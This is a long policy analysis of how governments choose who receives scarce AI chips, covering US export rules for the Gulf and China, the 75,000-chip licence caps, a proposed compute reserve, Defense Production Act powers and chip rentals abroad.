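None of this happened, because the Commerce Department announced on 12 May 2025, three days before companies had to comply, that it was rescinding the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that the department also told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule. There is therefore no record of how officials would have divided a country's allocation, or whether companies would have changed suppliers to get approved.

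### The Gulf agreements and the March 2026 draft

The Trump administration then negotiated with individual governments. The Indian Express' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*, a Reuters report, describes agreements under which the United States would send chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and both would invest in the United States. Saudi Arabia also had to give the US government assurances before it could buy advanced chips.

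The United States could bargain in this way because Gulf buyers needed its permission. It did not have to limit the total number of chips. The Gulf states could not avoid this requirement for permission by offering Nvidia more money, but they could offer the US government something else it wanted.

In March 2026, officials were considering similar terms for most of the world, including close allies. Reuters saw a draft in which the conditions depended on the size of the installation.

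| Size of installation | Conditions in the draft |
| --- | --- |
| Under 1,000 chips | Possibly a licence, unless the exporter monitors the chips and the buyer uses software that stops anyone linking them into a cluster |
| Up to 100,000 | Assurances from the buyer's government |
| Up to 200,000 | Possibly visits from US export officials too |
| 200,000 or more | Possibly investment in US data centres, or security guarantees |

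The steps would have determined how much a buyer and its government had to do in return for chips. None of these numbers is a quota, because ten countries could each have received 300,000 chips if they had accepted the terms and US officials had agreed.

If the United States approves large orders from whichever countries promise to invest most, the investment condition works much like an auction. Rich countries would win, as they would under price rationing, and the government would give up some of its power to choose who receives chips. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, told Reuters that the rule could reduce smuggling and make large data centres more secure. But he thought the licence requirements were too broad and was concerned that the administration meant to use them as leverage over allies.

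A buyer that wanted 240,000 chips could also try to avoid the top step by building three sites of 80,000 chips each. Officials would need to decide when separate sites count as one installation.

The draft was not final. The Commerce Department confirmed only that it was debating new rules, which it said would follow the Gulf agreements and would not resemble the Biden framework.

### The terms for selling H200s to China

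China was a separate case. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has about the same processing power as the H100 but better memory, and it is now two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for applications to export chips to buyers in China or Macau, provided the chips have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify.

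The regulation has one limit on volume. An exporter must show that the total TPP of a product sent to China and Macau is no more than half the total TPP of the same product that it has shipped to US customers for use in the United States. The count starts when the product first went on sale in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped 1.6 million H200s to US customers, it could send up to 800,000 to China and Macau.

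The limit favours the chipmaker that sold more of its product in the US, but it doesn't affect which Chinese company gets the chips. Nvidia could comply by sending all 800,000 chips to Alibaba. The limit also can't grow much, since US customers have largely moved on to newer chips.

Other parts of the regulation deal with recipients. The exporter must certify that the chips are not for military use and that no company on certain US blacklists is a party to the sale or will get remote access. It must list any cloud customers from China, Russia, Iran and five other places, and describe how the buyer screens customers and protects its buildings. It must confirm that the sales will not delay orders from US customers. Officials can still refuse a licence to an exporter that meets every condition. The bureau expected about 100 more applications a year, few enough for officials to examine each buyer.

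Some widely reported terms are not in the regulation. For example, Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* lists a 25 per cent US share of the revenue among the regulation's conditions. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) describes this charge as a tariff on H200s that enter the United States on their way to China. The regulation makes that route unavoidable, because an independent laboratory in the United States must test at least a sample of every shipment.

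The ceiling of about a million chips is not in the text either. Trump's team set it earlier in the process as an upper bound on shipments to China, according to Bloomberg's sources in The Business Times' *US mulls capping Nvidia H200 sales at 75,000 per Chinese customer*. It was much lower than the figure Nvidia had proposed, but some officials still thought it too high, because a million H200s in one cluster would form one of the world's largest supercomputers. Partly for that reason, officials were discussing a limit of 75,000 chips for each Chinese company in March 2026, enough for a data centre of roughly 100 megawatts. Alibaba and ByteDance had each told Nvidia they wanted more than twice as many.

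Officials did adopt the figure of 75,000, but as a term of the licences. In May 2026 Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026), another Reuters report, reported that around ten companies had US approval and that each could buy up to 75,000 chips. Ten companies could buy 750,000 in total, and reaching a million would take at least 14, so the limit per customer would have stopped sales before the overall ceiling did. Because the limit is a licence term, officials can change it for the next applicant without amending the regulation.

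That discretion attracts lobbying. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* reports a congressional committee's summary of evidence from Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter. According to the summary, the Commerce Department showed Nvidia its proposed conditions in early 2026, Nvidia asked Alibaba and ByteDance for comments, and Teter passed their views to US officials. It isn't clear whether the department changed anything as a result.

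### What a limit per customer does

Under a uniform limit, each buyer gets its full order or the limit, whichever is smaller, provided there are enough chips. Suppose two large developers each order 200,000 chips, a search company orders 43,000 and a carmaker orders 4,000. With a limit of 75,000, each developer gets 75,000 chips, and the search company and the carmaker get their full orders.

| Buyer | Order | Share of orders | Chips under the limit | Share of chips |
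| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each large developer | 200,000 | 45% | 75,000 | 38% |
| Search company | 43,000 | 10% | 43,000 | 22% |
| Carmaker | 4,000 | 1% | 4,000 | 2% |

A limit on how many chips each customer can buy shifts share from large developers to small buyers, whereas price rationing usually does the reverse. A per-customer limit can therefore partly address a government's worry about one company getting too far ahead, which a limit on the total could not do.

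But a uniform limit can only make the buyers' shares more equal. It lets the government narrow the leader's advantage, but not put another company ahead or exclude one buyer while supplying the rest. To supply the search company but not the developers, officials would have to refuse the developers' licences.

The limit also depends on what counts as one customer. A group that wants 200,000 chips could order 75,000 through each of two subsidiaries and 50,000 through a third. To prevent this, officials would have to treat all companies under the same parent as one buyer and add up their purchases from every chipmaker. They would also have to count chips bought through a distributor against the company that finally receives them, because the approved distributors for H200s include Lenovo and Foxconn.

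In March, Bloomberg's sources said AMD's chips would count towards the same 75,000-chip limit as Nvidia's, but the licensing records suggest officials did not apply the limit that way. The House Foreign Affairs Committee released these normally confidential records in November, in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). They show that the chip companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that the bureau approved about 880,000, roughly a quarter. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) gives the approvals for several groups.

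| Group | Approved from Nvidia | Approved from AMD | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tencent | 75,000 | About 75,000, for a subsidiary | About 150,000 |
| ByteDance | About 75,000 | About 75,000, for a subsidiary | About 150,000 |
| Didi | 24,780 | 75,000 | 99,780 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | None reported | 75,000 |

Apparently the limit applied either to each chipmaker's sales or to each legal entity, so a group that ordered from both chipmakers could get twice as many chips. Tencent got about twice as many as Alibaba, although Alibaba had asked for more than six times as many. A limit on whole groups would instead have given each of them 75,000 chips.

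Eastland and Ford report that officials granted Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD licences for all the chips they requested. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*, Baidu asked for 43,000 chips and BYD for 4,000, so a limit of 75,000 would not have affected either company.

The bureau approved Tencent's orders even though the company had been on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies since January 2025. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, doubts that the Commerce Department carried out a serious security review. Nvidia says that the process took more than half a year and that the approvals came with strict conditions.

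Some approved buyers were obscure. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* describes a New York Times investigation of New Matrix, a company that passed the US review. Reporters found an empty building at its address, and corporate records linked its owners to a private equity firm under US restrictions. Two analysts thought New Matrix might be a front for companies connected to that firm. A rule that counts affiliates together would catch such a buyer only if officials knew who owned it. The Standard's *ZTE among Chinese firms licensed to purchase Nvidias H200 chips documents show* names more licensed buyers whose ownership officials would also have to check, including a unit of the telecoms company ZTE and a subsidiary of the cloud firm Kingsoft.

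### The applications for Southeast Asia

Most of Chinese companies' early requests for H200s were for data centres outside China, according to The Business Times, including an application by Alibaba for Malaysia. Applications for ByteDance and Alibaba to receive H200s in Southeast Asia covered 1.12 million chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security returned these applications without action, neither approving nor refusing them.

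The January regulation explains this, not the reported ceiling of a million chips, which applied to shipments to China. The regulation relaxed the policy only for buyers located in China or Macau and kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies elsewhere. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told lawmakers that the rules did not let Chinese companies use the chips to build data centres overseas that would compete with the large American cloud firms.

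Alibaba could therefore get a licence for H200s in China but not for the same chips in Malaysia. This probably also accounts for much of the gap between the roughly 950,000 chips Alibaba requested and the 75,000 officials approved, so the limit per customer probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

Alibaba could still use advanced chips in Southeast Asia by renting them, a route that a new US rule restricted in November 2026.

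### Beijing's own approvals

A chip with a US licence could enter mainland China only if the Chinese government also agreed, and that government wanted its companies to buy more chips from domestic suppliers such as Huawei.

Earlier in 2026, Reuters reported that Beijing had conditionally approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, with other companies waiting. But a source quoted in The Standard's *China gives nod to ByteDance Alibaba and Tencent* said that the licences were too restrictive and that customers were not yet placing orders. By May, about ten companies had US approval but none had received chips. Khaleej Times attributes this partly to Chinese companies pulling back after guidance from Beijing.

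In July Beijing tried a more selective approach. Officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, the AI developer DeepSeek and others that they could buy some H200s, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Each company had to state how many chips it wanted and why. Officials had not yet decided how many to allow, though the total might be under 200,000. Officials wanted companies to train models on the H200s and favour Chinese chips for running them, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

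Beijing told particular companies that they could buy chips before it had decided the total to allow, so the total could affect only how many chips each company got. By asking companies why they wanted the chips, officials could also distinguish between two uses of the same chip, which an import quota could not do.

A Chinese company could get no more H200s than the smallest of three quantities: what it ordered, what the United States licensed and what China let in. In the early plan, Beijing allowed three companies a total of 400,000 chips, an average of more than 133,000 each. If Nvidia could sell each company only 75,000, the US limit would have held their total to 225,000. China's restrictions were later tighter. Several large internet companies obtained only about 10,000 H200s each over a few months, according to one of CNA's sources. If one of them had a US licence for 75,000, doubling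 that limit would not have changed how many chips it received.

### What China received

On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first deliveries under China's case-by-case import licences went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. James puts each company's US allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. The US licensing records, which list 75,000 chips from each chipmaker, are better evidence for the size of the allowance.

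Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That figure covers the whole Hopper generation, which includes the H200. At an illustrative price of $20,000 each, that would be 120,000 chips. Yet two of CNA's sources said in November that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of them as sales or the sources' estimate was too high. Either way, the 880,000 approvals do not reliably show how many chips Chinese companies have.

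By the end of October, buyers outside the official channels in mainland China were paying more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. A company with permission from both governments could get chips for which others would pay far more, so it gained a quota rent without holding a tradable permit. Anyone who can supply a buyer without permission can also profit from this price gap. A Chinese university with close ties to the military bought H200s in October although it was on a US blacklist, according to The Straits Times.

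The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She gave no reason. Nvidia had removed Jensen Huang, the strongest advocate of these exports, the week before, and US lawmakers were pressing for tighter controls. A US export licence permits a sale but does not require the chipmaker to make one, so even a company that both governments have approved can no longer get H200s from Nvidia.

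## Can a government choose by buying chips, ordering their delivery or running its own computers?

A government that wants chips to reach a particular buyer could buy them and resell them, order a chipmaker to serve that buyer first, or run its own computers and decide who may use them. It could do any of these without a quota, but some achieve very little unless chips are scarce.

### The compute reserve

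Sastry and colleagues suggest a compute reserve, which one or more governments could own, as an alternative to a quota. The reserve would buy chips at the market price, so chipmakers would still have a reason to build fabs. Its owners could release more chips later if they wanted AI to develop faster.

Sastry and colleagues suggest that the reserve could recover some of its costs by using the chips it holds for graphics, less risky AI projects or a joint international research project. They add that the operator could refuse to sell or rent large numbers of chips to buyers it had not vetted. This would let the reserve choose who receives its chips without needing a quota, because it owns them. Sastry and colleagues don't explain how the vetting would work.

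In their example, the reserve reviews the evidence every six months. At its first review, it decides that AI is moving somewhat too fast for society to adapt. It fills half of every order from the previous six months, buys the other half itself, and keeps those chips for at least another six months.

In the earlier market with four buyers and a list price of $30,000, halving every order would give A 250,000 chips, B 150,000, the cloud firm 200,000 and the universities 25,000, for a total of 625,000. A quota of 625,000 with price rationing would give A 500,000, B 125,000 and the others nothing. Halving every order is much better for small buyers, but it doesn't select among buyers, because each buyer's share of the chips stays the same. To select, the reserve would have to fill different fractions of different orders, such as none of A's and all of the universities'.

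Buyers would also learn to order twice what they need. If all four did so, they would order 2.5 million chips, and half of that is the 1.25 million they originally wanted. To prevent this, the reserve would have to decide how many chips to release before looking at the orders, which would make it a quota with the government as the seller.

The reserve in this example also slows AI less than it might seem to, because it eventually releases the chips. Suppose manufacturers make 100 units of compute in the first six months, output grows by a factor of 2.5 a year (roughly the recent pace), and the reserve holds half of all new chips for six months.

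| Six-month period | Made | Held back | Released, including chips held earlier | Released as a share of output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Second | 158 | 79 | 129 | 82% |
| Third | 250 | 125 | 204 | 82% |
| Fourth | 395 | 198 | 323 | 82% |

From the second period on, buyers are a little under three months behind where they would have been, but their supply grows as fast as before. To slow that growth, the reserve would have to hold back a rising share of chips or keep them for longer and longer.

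Sastry and colleagues cite the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the oil producers' group OPEC and central banks as signs that a compute reserve is feasible. These bodies mainly manage total supply, so they are better precedents for slowing AI than for choosing who gets chips.

### What a reserve would cost

Sastry and colleagues warn of large up-front costs but give no figure. Epoch AI's total of roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 allows a rough estimate. If sales grew 2.5-fold every year, about 12 million of those were sold in 2025 (20 million × (1 − 1/2.5)), and the same growth would bring 2026 sales to about 30 million.

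Nvidia's B200 has about 2.3 times the processing power of an H100. Assuming a B200 costs $30,000, an H100-equivalent costs about $13,000, and buying a year's output would cost about $390 billion. At $10,000 to $15,000 per H100-equivalent, the total would be $300 billion to $450 billion.

Six months of sales at the 2026 average come to about $195 billion, so the reserve in the example would hold chips worth about $98 billion. The government would get much of that money back by reselling the chips. Its lasting loss would be the fall in their value while it held them, plus interest.

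| Fall in value over six months | Loss on chips held | Interest at 4% a year | Total for six months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $0 | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| 10% | $10 billion | $2 billion | $12 billion |
| 20% | $20 billion | $2 billion | $22 billion |

It is hard to say which row is most realistic. Sarı's index of advertised rents fell by about 40 per cent for the oldest chips between October 2024 and November 2026, or roughly 12 per cent every six months. But it rose for chips from 2020 to 2023, because of the shortage. A reserve would also create a shortage, which would support the value of the chips it held.

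That shortage could make the reserve profitable. In the four-buyer market, the government would pay $37.5 billion for 1,250,000 chips at $30,000 each. If it sold 800,000 of them to the highest bidders at $50,000 to $70,000 each, it would take in $40 billion to $56 billion and still have 450,000 chips. It would thus collect the quota rent, much as it would by auctioning permits.

Choosing among buyers would reduce that income. If the reserve refused to sell to A and charged everyone else the same price, it could take in at most $35 billion, by selling 700,000 chips to B and the cloud firm at $50,000 each. That would not cover the original purchase. A reserve that had to cover its costs would therefore be under pressure to sell to the richest buyer, even if officials had set it up partly because that buyer worried them.

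All of this depends on the reserve paying $30,000 per chip. Sastry and colleagues say it would pay "fair market value", but it's unclear what that means when one body buys almost all the chips. They expect the extra demand to raise prices, but note that such a large buyer might be able to bargain them down. A chipmaker that saw the reserve reselling its chips for $60,000 could reasonably argue that $60,000 was the market value.

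### Three powers in the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950, a US law passed during the Korean War, could already serve some of the purposes of a reserve. It gives the president broad powers over industry for national defence, and Sastry and colleagues mention it as one way for a reserve to get its chips. Three of its powers are relevant here, and they differ a good deal in how much choice they give the government over who receives chips.

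By law, a supplier must fill a government's priority order before its other orders. Suppose the quota is 800,000 chips and the government places a priority order for 100,000. That leaves 700,000 for everyone else, so A still gets 500,000 and B gets 200,000 instead of 300,000. The government chose who gained the 100,000 chips, but prices determined that B lost them. If there were enough chips for everyone, the priority order would change only who got theirs first.

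The goods don't have to go to a government agency. AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) reports that Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush used the Act to make suppliers keep sending electricity and natural gas to California's utilities during an energy crisis. A president might likewise be able to make suppliers deliver chips to a favoured AI developer after deciding that national defence required it.

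The second power is allocation, which lets the president divide up the supply of a material directly. This is the closest the Act comes to letting the government choose every recipient. The government could in principle assign Nvidia's whole output to named recipients, as the War Production Board's agencies did with steel. In April 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the power to hold back exports of certain masks and gloves while it decided whether to keep them in the country.

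Before controlling how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government can't meet its defence needs in any other way without seriously disrupting civilian supply. Dodge (2024), in *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act*, also treats both findings as conditions for priority orders, and thinks that a GPU shortage could satisfy them. The Act's wording fits allocation better than priority orders, since a single priority order hardly controls the whole market. A quota would make chips scarce by definition, so it might help a president to make the first finding, though a court might not be persuaded by a shortage that the government had caused.

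The third power lets the government buy goods "for Government use or resale", which is roughly what a compute reserve would do. Dodge argues that GPUs probably qualify, and that a president could use the power to build a public cloud of government computers for researchers and others. The president must first declare that the goods are essential to defence, that industry would not otherwise supply enough of them, and that buying them is the most practical and cost-effective solution. Purchases above $50 million also need an act of Congress.

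Presidents can waive these conditions in a national emergency or to prevent a severe shortfall, and Dodge says they often do. Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026) describes an October 2026 waiver that allowed purchases meant to expand US petroleum production and refining.

The purpose of the purchases is a harder obstacle. The Act allows purchases to create, maintain, protect, expand or restore domestic industry. A public cloud fits that purpose fairly well, but buying chips for a reserve to keep them off the market would fit it badly, and a chipmaker or a disappointed customer would have good grounds to sue.

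The money would also run out quickly. The fund that pays for these purchases can carry over at most $750 million from year to year. At $30,000 each, that would buy 25,000 B200s, or about 57,000 H100-equivalents. At the 2026 rate, the world buys that much compute in about 17 hours.

The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) reports that the Defense Department has asked for about $30.4 billion for its work under the Act in fiscal year 2027, largely for chemicals, minerals, missiles and munitions. All of that money would pay for less than a tenth of a year's AI chips. Dodge's public cloud would cost much less. The $588 million that Congress provided in 2024 would have bought nearly 20,000 H100s at $30,000 each.

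The government also lacks the powers to seize property and control prices, which would make a reserve cheaper. The original Act granted both, but Congress let them expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. Officials can now use the Act to have their chip orders filled first, but they have to pay for the chips and can't cap what Nvidia charges other customers.

### Has anyone used the Act on AI chips?

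No administration appears to have used the Act to send AI chips to a chosen buyer, but presidents have used it for related purposes. Dodge writes that President Reagan used it to support research into machine intelligence and microelectronics, and cites President Biden's 2023 decision to support US production of circuit boards and advanced packaging. Biden also used the Act that year to order AI companies to share safety test results with the government. President Trump repealed that order at the start of his second term.

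In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against the AI developer Anthropic, which would not let the military use its models without restrictions. Dodge told AP that nobody had ever used the Act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe, or to dictate its terms of service. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argued that the law's ambiguities could help either side and that the outcome would depend on exactly what the government demanded. That dispute was about software. An order for standard chips at the usual price would be a much easier case, because the Act was written for that kind of order.

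In November 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy discussed using the Act to put pressure on Nvidia's board, according to a Washington Post report described in Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law to force Nvidia*. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive, and President Trump wanted him back. The officials could have made Nvidia shift production to military projects, which would have left fewer chips for its commercial customers.

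The Pentagon denied that the discussions took place, according to The Daily Beast's *Leak Reveals Pentagon Pete’s Wild Plan to Reinstate Sex-Mad CEO*. Bill Greenwalt, an expert on the Act, told the Post that the law did not support tying up Nvidia in government contracts for this purpose, and that restricting its exports would have given officials more leverage. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November anyway. If the Post is right, officials were interested in priority orders mainly because the orders could harm Nvidia's other business. An administration could make the same threat to get Nvidia to drop a particular customer, without placing an order.

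The US government may soon lose the option of ordering priority delivery under the Defense Production Act. A temporary funding law moved the Act's expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). Congress previously let most of the Act lapse in autumn 2025. Agencies could not issue new priority contracts during that lapse, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, although the law firm thinks they could arguably still place priority orders under contracts that already had priority status.

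A House committee voted 41 to 0 in April 2026 for a bill that would renew the Act until 2031. The bill would make it easier to buy chips for a reserve, because it would raise the limit on the fund to $2 billion and large purchases would no longer need an act of Congress. But it would allow priority orders only in response to a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency, so the government would find it harder to order Nvidia to serve someone first.

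### First call for American buyers

The GAIN AI Act would have ranked buyers by country. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wanted chipmakers to offer advanced AI chips to US companies before selling them to China. The Senate included a version in its annual defence bill in October 2025, but Congress dropped it from the final law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia led the lobbying against it, with the White House's support. At a hearing in December 2026, Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat the bill.

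Suppose developer A is Chinese and the other three buyers are American. Without a quota, chipmakers can fill every order, so giving Americans priority changes nothing. Under a quota of 800,000 chips, the Americans get the 750,000 they want and A gets the remaining 50,000, a tenth of what it would get under price rationing. A priority rule affects who gets chips only when demand exceeds supply, and its effect grows as the quota tightens.

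The price at which Americans have first call also matters. If they can buy at the list price of $30,000, they take all the chips they want. If they have to match A's offer of up to $80,000, none of them will, and A gets its full 500,000. The rule also doesn't let officials choose which Americans get chips. B and the universities have the same right, so if Americans alone wanted more chips than the quota allows, the chips would again go to the highest bidders or to the buyers the chipmaker chose.

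A weaker version of the idea applies to the H200 and similar chips. The January 2026 export rule requires exporters to certify that sales to China won't leave US customers short, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). The rule doesn't give an American company that is still waiting for chips a right to buy them. The company can only hope that officials will consider supply insufficient and refuse the export.

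Banks has since proposed excluding some buyers rather than ranking them. His AI Overwatch Act would block, for at least 18 months, sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which came after the H200's. Eastland reported on 4 December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to add the act to this year's defence bill, which had not yet passed. The ban would keep Blackwell chips from Chinese buyers even if American companies had all the chips they wanted.

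### Chips in return for accepting regulation

Haydn Belfield, one of Sastry's co-authors, proposes using access to chips to get AI companies to accept regulation (*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, 2024). Only developers who submit to oversight would be able to build up the huge stocks of new chips that frontier models need.

At first, a developer would have to tell the government about its planned training runs, security, large data centres and safety test results. Later it might need approval before starting a large run or releasing a model. Belfield wants the scheme to apply only to the largest models, starting with those that take more than 10^26 operations to train, and expects it to cover about five to ten companies.

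The same condition would apply to countries. A new International AI Agency would certify each country's regulations, and countries without a certificate could not import the most advanced chips. To enforce this, governments would give every such chip an identity number, record each change of owner and conduct random audits.

This scheme selects buyers by their conduct, as charging riskier buyers more permits per chip does, except that a developer who refused oversight could not buy a large number of chips at any price. It sets no limit on the total, and it is easier to run than risk weights because the government doesn't need to know what buyers would pay. Refusing a buyer would be difficult. Turning down one of the ten largest AI companies would stop billions of dollars of sales, and the company would know how reluctant the government was to do that.

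Scarcity can weaken a developer's incentive to join by raising the price of chips, so Belfield's observation that advanced chips are in short supply only partly supports the idea that scarcity would encourage developers to join. Without a quota, A buys 500,000 chips at $30,000 each. Each chip is worth $80,000 to A, so it gains $25 billion. If A can buy the chips only by accepting oversight, it should be willing to accept oversight that costs it up to $25 billion. Under a quota of 800,000 chips, the price rises to between $50,000 and $70,000, and A gains only $5 billion to $15 billion, so it has less to lose by staying out.

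A quota gives developers a stronger incentive to join a voluntary scheme. Suppose developers who join can buy chips at $30,000 each and everyone else has to compete for the rest. Without a quota, nobody needs to join, because chips cost $30,000 anyway. With a quota, joining saves developer A $20,000 to $40,000 per chip, or $10 billion to $20 billion in total. The AI Diffusion Rule similarly exempted approved companies from a national limit that still applied to others. However, someone would have to hold the price down for members, and chipmakers would earn less on each chip sold to them than they could from other buyers.

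### Publicly run computers

Governments already choose on a small scale when they build or rent computers and decide who may use them. Sastry and colleagues treat this as a standard example of allocating compute. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) classes both the US National AI Research Resource and Europe's EuroHPC as programmes that pool publicly funded computing for broad access. The two programmes differ in size and in whom they favour.

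The pilot of the US programme had about 5,000 H100-equivalents, or one for every 4,000 that manufacturers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. If half of the world's compute was in the United States, the pilot had about 0.05 per cent of the country's total. Reviewers choose among proposals from researchers and teachers.

EuroHPC, a partnership between the European Union and national governments, runs much larger machines. The biggest, Jupiter in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. Start-ups and small companies, as well as researchers, can apply for free computing time through the EU's AI Factories, which are centres built around such supercomputers. This favours the kind of buyer that drops out first when chips are rationed by price.

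South Korea has gone furthest in picking individual companies. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams to develop national AI models with state support, including access to GPUs, and said it would narrow the field through regular reviews. In the first review, in January 2026, it dropped Naver Cloud and NC AI. Naver, one of the country's largest technology companies, could easily have outbid some of the remaining teams, but it lost its place because reviewers decided it had relied too heavily on part of a Chinese model.

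South Korea also plans a larger public share of compute. Nvidia announced in October 2025 that it would supply the country with more than 260,000 GPUs, about 50,000 of them for the government's programme. If deliveries follow that plan, officials will decide who uses nearly a fifth of those chips.

In all three programmes, officials decide who gets extra compute, but they can't stop anyone else from buying or renting it. Naver, for example, can keep training models on its own chips. Public computers can therefore help universities but are of little use against a company that a government considers dangerous. Sastry and colleagues point out that compute helps only people with the skills to use it, and that poorly supervised public funding has paid for unjustifiably risky research in other fields.

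They also mention that many economists think governments should give people money instead of goods. For compute, the better choice depends partly on scarcity. When chips are easy to buy, a grant lets a university choose the hardware that suits it. Under a quota of 800,000 chips, the universities in the example would need an extra $15,000 to $35,000 per chip to match the clearing price, and the chipmaker would get that money. A government that already owned a computer could give them time on it without entering the bidding.

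A public computer also has the advantage of keeping the chips under the government's control, so officials can end a project's access the same day if it breaks the rules. They can't do that with chips they have resold, so a compute reserve would keep more power over recipients by renting out its chips than by selling them.

### What scarcity adds

Governments can refuse a buyer without a quota, as US export controls on China show, but a quota changes what happens when they favour one. If anyone can buy a chip at the list price, a government that sends chips to universities is giving them money or an earlier delivery date, and nobody else goes without. Under a binding quota, every chip the government directs to one buyer is unavailable to the others. Priority orders, first call on chips and public purchases then affect both who has compute and how much their rivals have. So a quota gives officials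 no power to choose, but it can make several of their existing powers much stronger.

Under a quota, a priority order would take chips from another customer. It would have done the same in autumn 2026, when Nvidia had far more orders than chips. But an ordinary shortage ends when factories catch up, and the government's extra influence ends with it, while a quota would let officials keep chips scarce for as long as they liked.

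A quota could also make it harder for a refused buyer to get chips from someone else. If A has no licence, a middleman could buy chips and resell them to A. Without a quota, the middleman pays $30,000 per chip and can charge A up to $80,000, for a profit of up to $50,000. Under a quota of 500,000, with A excluded, B takes 300,000 chips and the cloud firm takes the other 200,000 at $50,000 each. The middleman must then pay at least $50,000 per chip, so its profit is at most $30,000. Fewer chips are available, and more of them are held by buyers who badly want to keep them.

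That protection disappears if the chipmaker holds its price at $30,000, because anyone who reaches the front of the queue can again make up to $50,000 by supplying A. It is also weaker if A only needs to use the chips, because the cloud firm could rent all 200,000 of its chips to A without breaking its licence.

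## Does choosing who receives a chip decide who uses it?

Choosing who receives a chip determines who owns it, but the owner can let somebody else use it. Even without a licence, developer A would pay up to $80,000 to use a chip that is worth $50,000 to the cloud firm, so both would gain if A rented it. A government that wants to keep A from training large models therefore needs to regulate the use of chips as well as their sale.

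The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies in 2022 but did not clearly restrict rentals until November 2026. By then, Chinese developers were renting a large part of the compute they could use for their most advanced models.

### How a refused buyer can still get compute

Renting is the simplest way for a developer to use chips it did not receive. The developer sends its programs and data to a data centre over a network and gets the results back. This requires no smuggling, but the developer depends on a provider that may later cut it off.

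Through resale, a refused company gets the physical chips from a middleman who is allowed to buy them. The middleman usually hides the real customer from the chipmaker. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, relays reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and the cloud company Megaspeed, and says some of the chips may have gone to China.

A company can also buy chips through an affiliate in another country. The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* reports that the United States tightened its rules in 2023 to stop Chinese companies doing this, and that many then turned to renting chips in Southeast Asia. The US rules now depend on where a buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, which works only if officials know who owns the buyer.

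Finally, some chips are already installed when a rule is introduced, and officials can refuse new deliveries much more easily than they can take those chips back. According to Hogan Lovells (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed in May 2026 that the headquarters test still applied, but did not require data centres to stop using chips they had already received without the right licence.

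### How much Chinese developers rent

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported in May that large cloud companies were investing more than $21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that Chinese customers had reserved much of the resulting compute for five to seven years. These contracts were legal, and would have been legal even if the data centres had been in the United States.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that rented chips made up about a fifth of China's AI compute in November 2026, and about a third of its compute suitable for training the most advanced models. That third was roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, about as much as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

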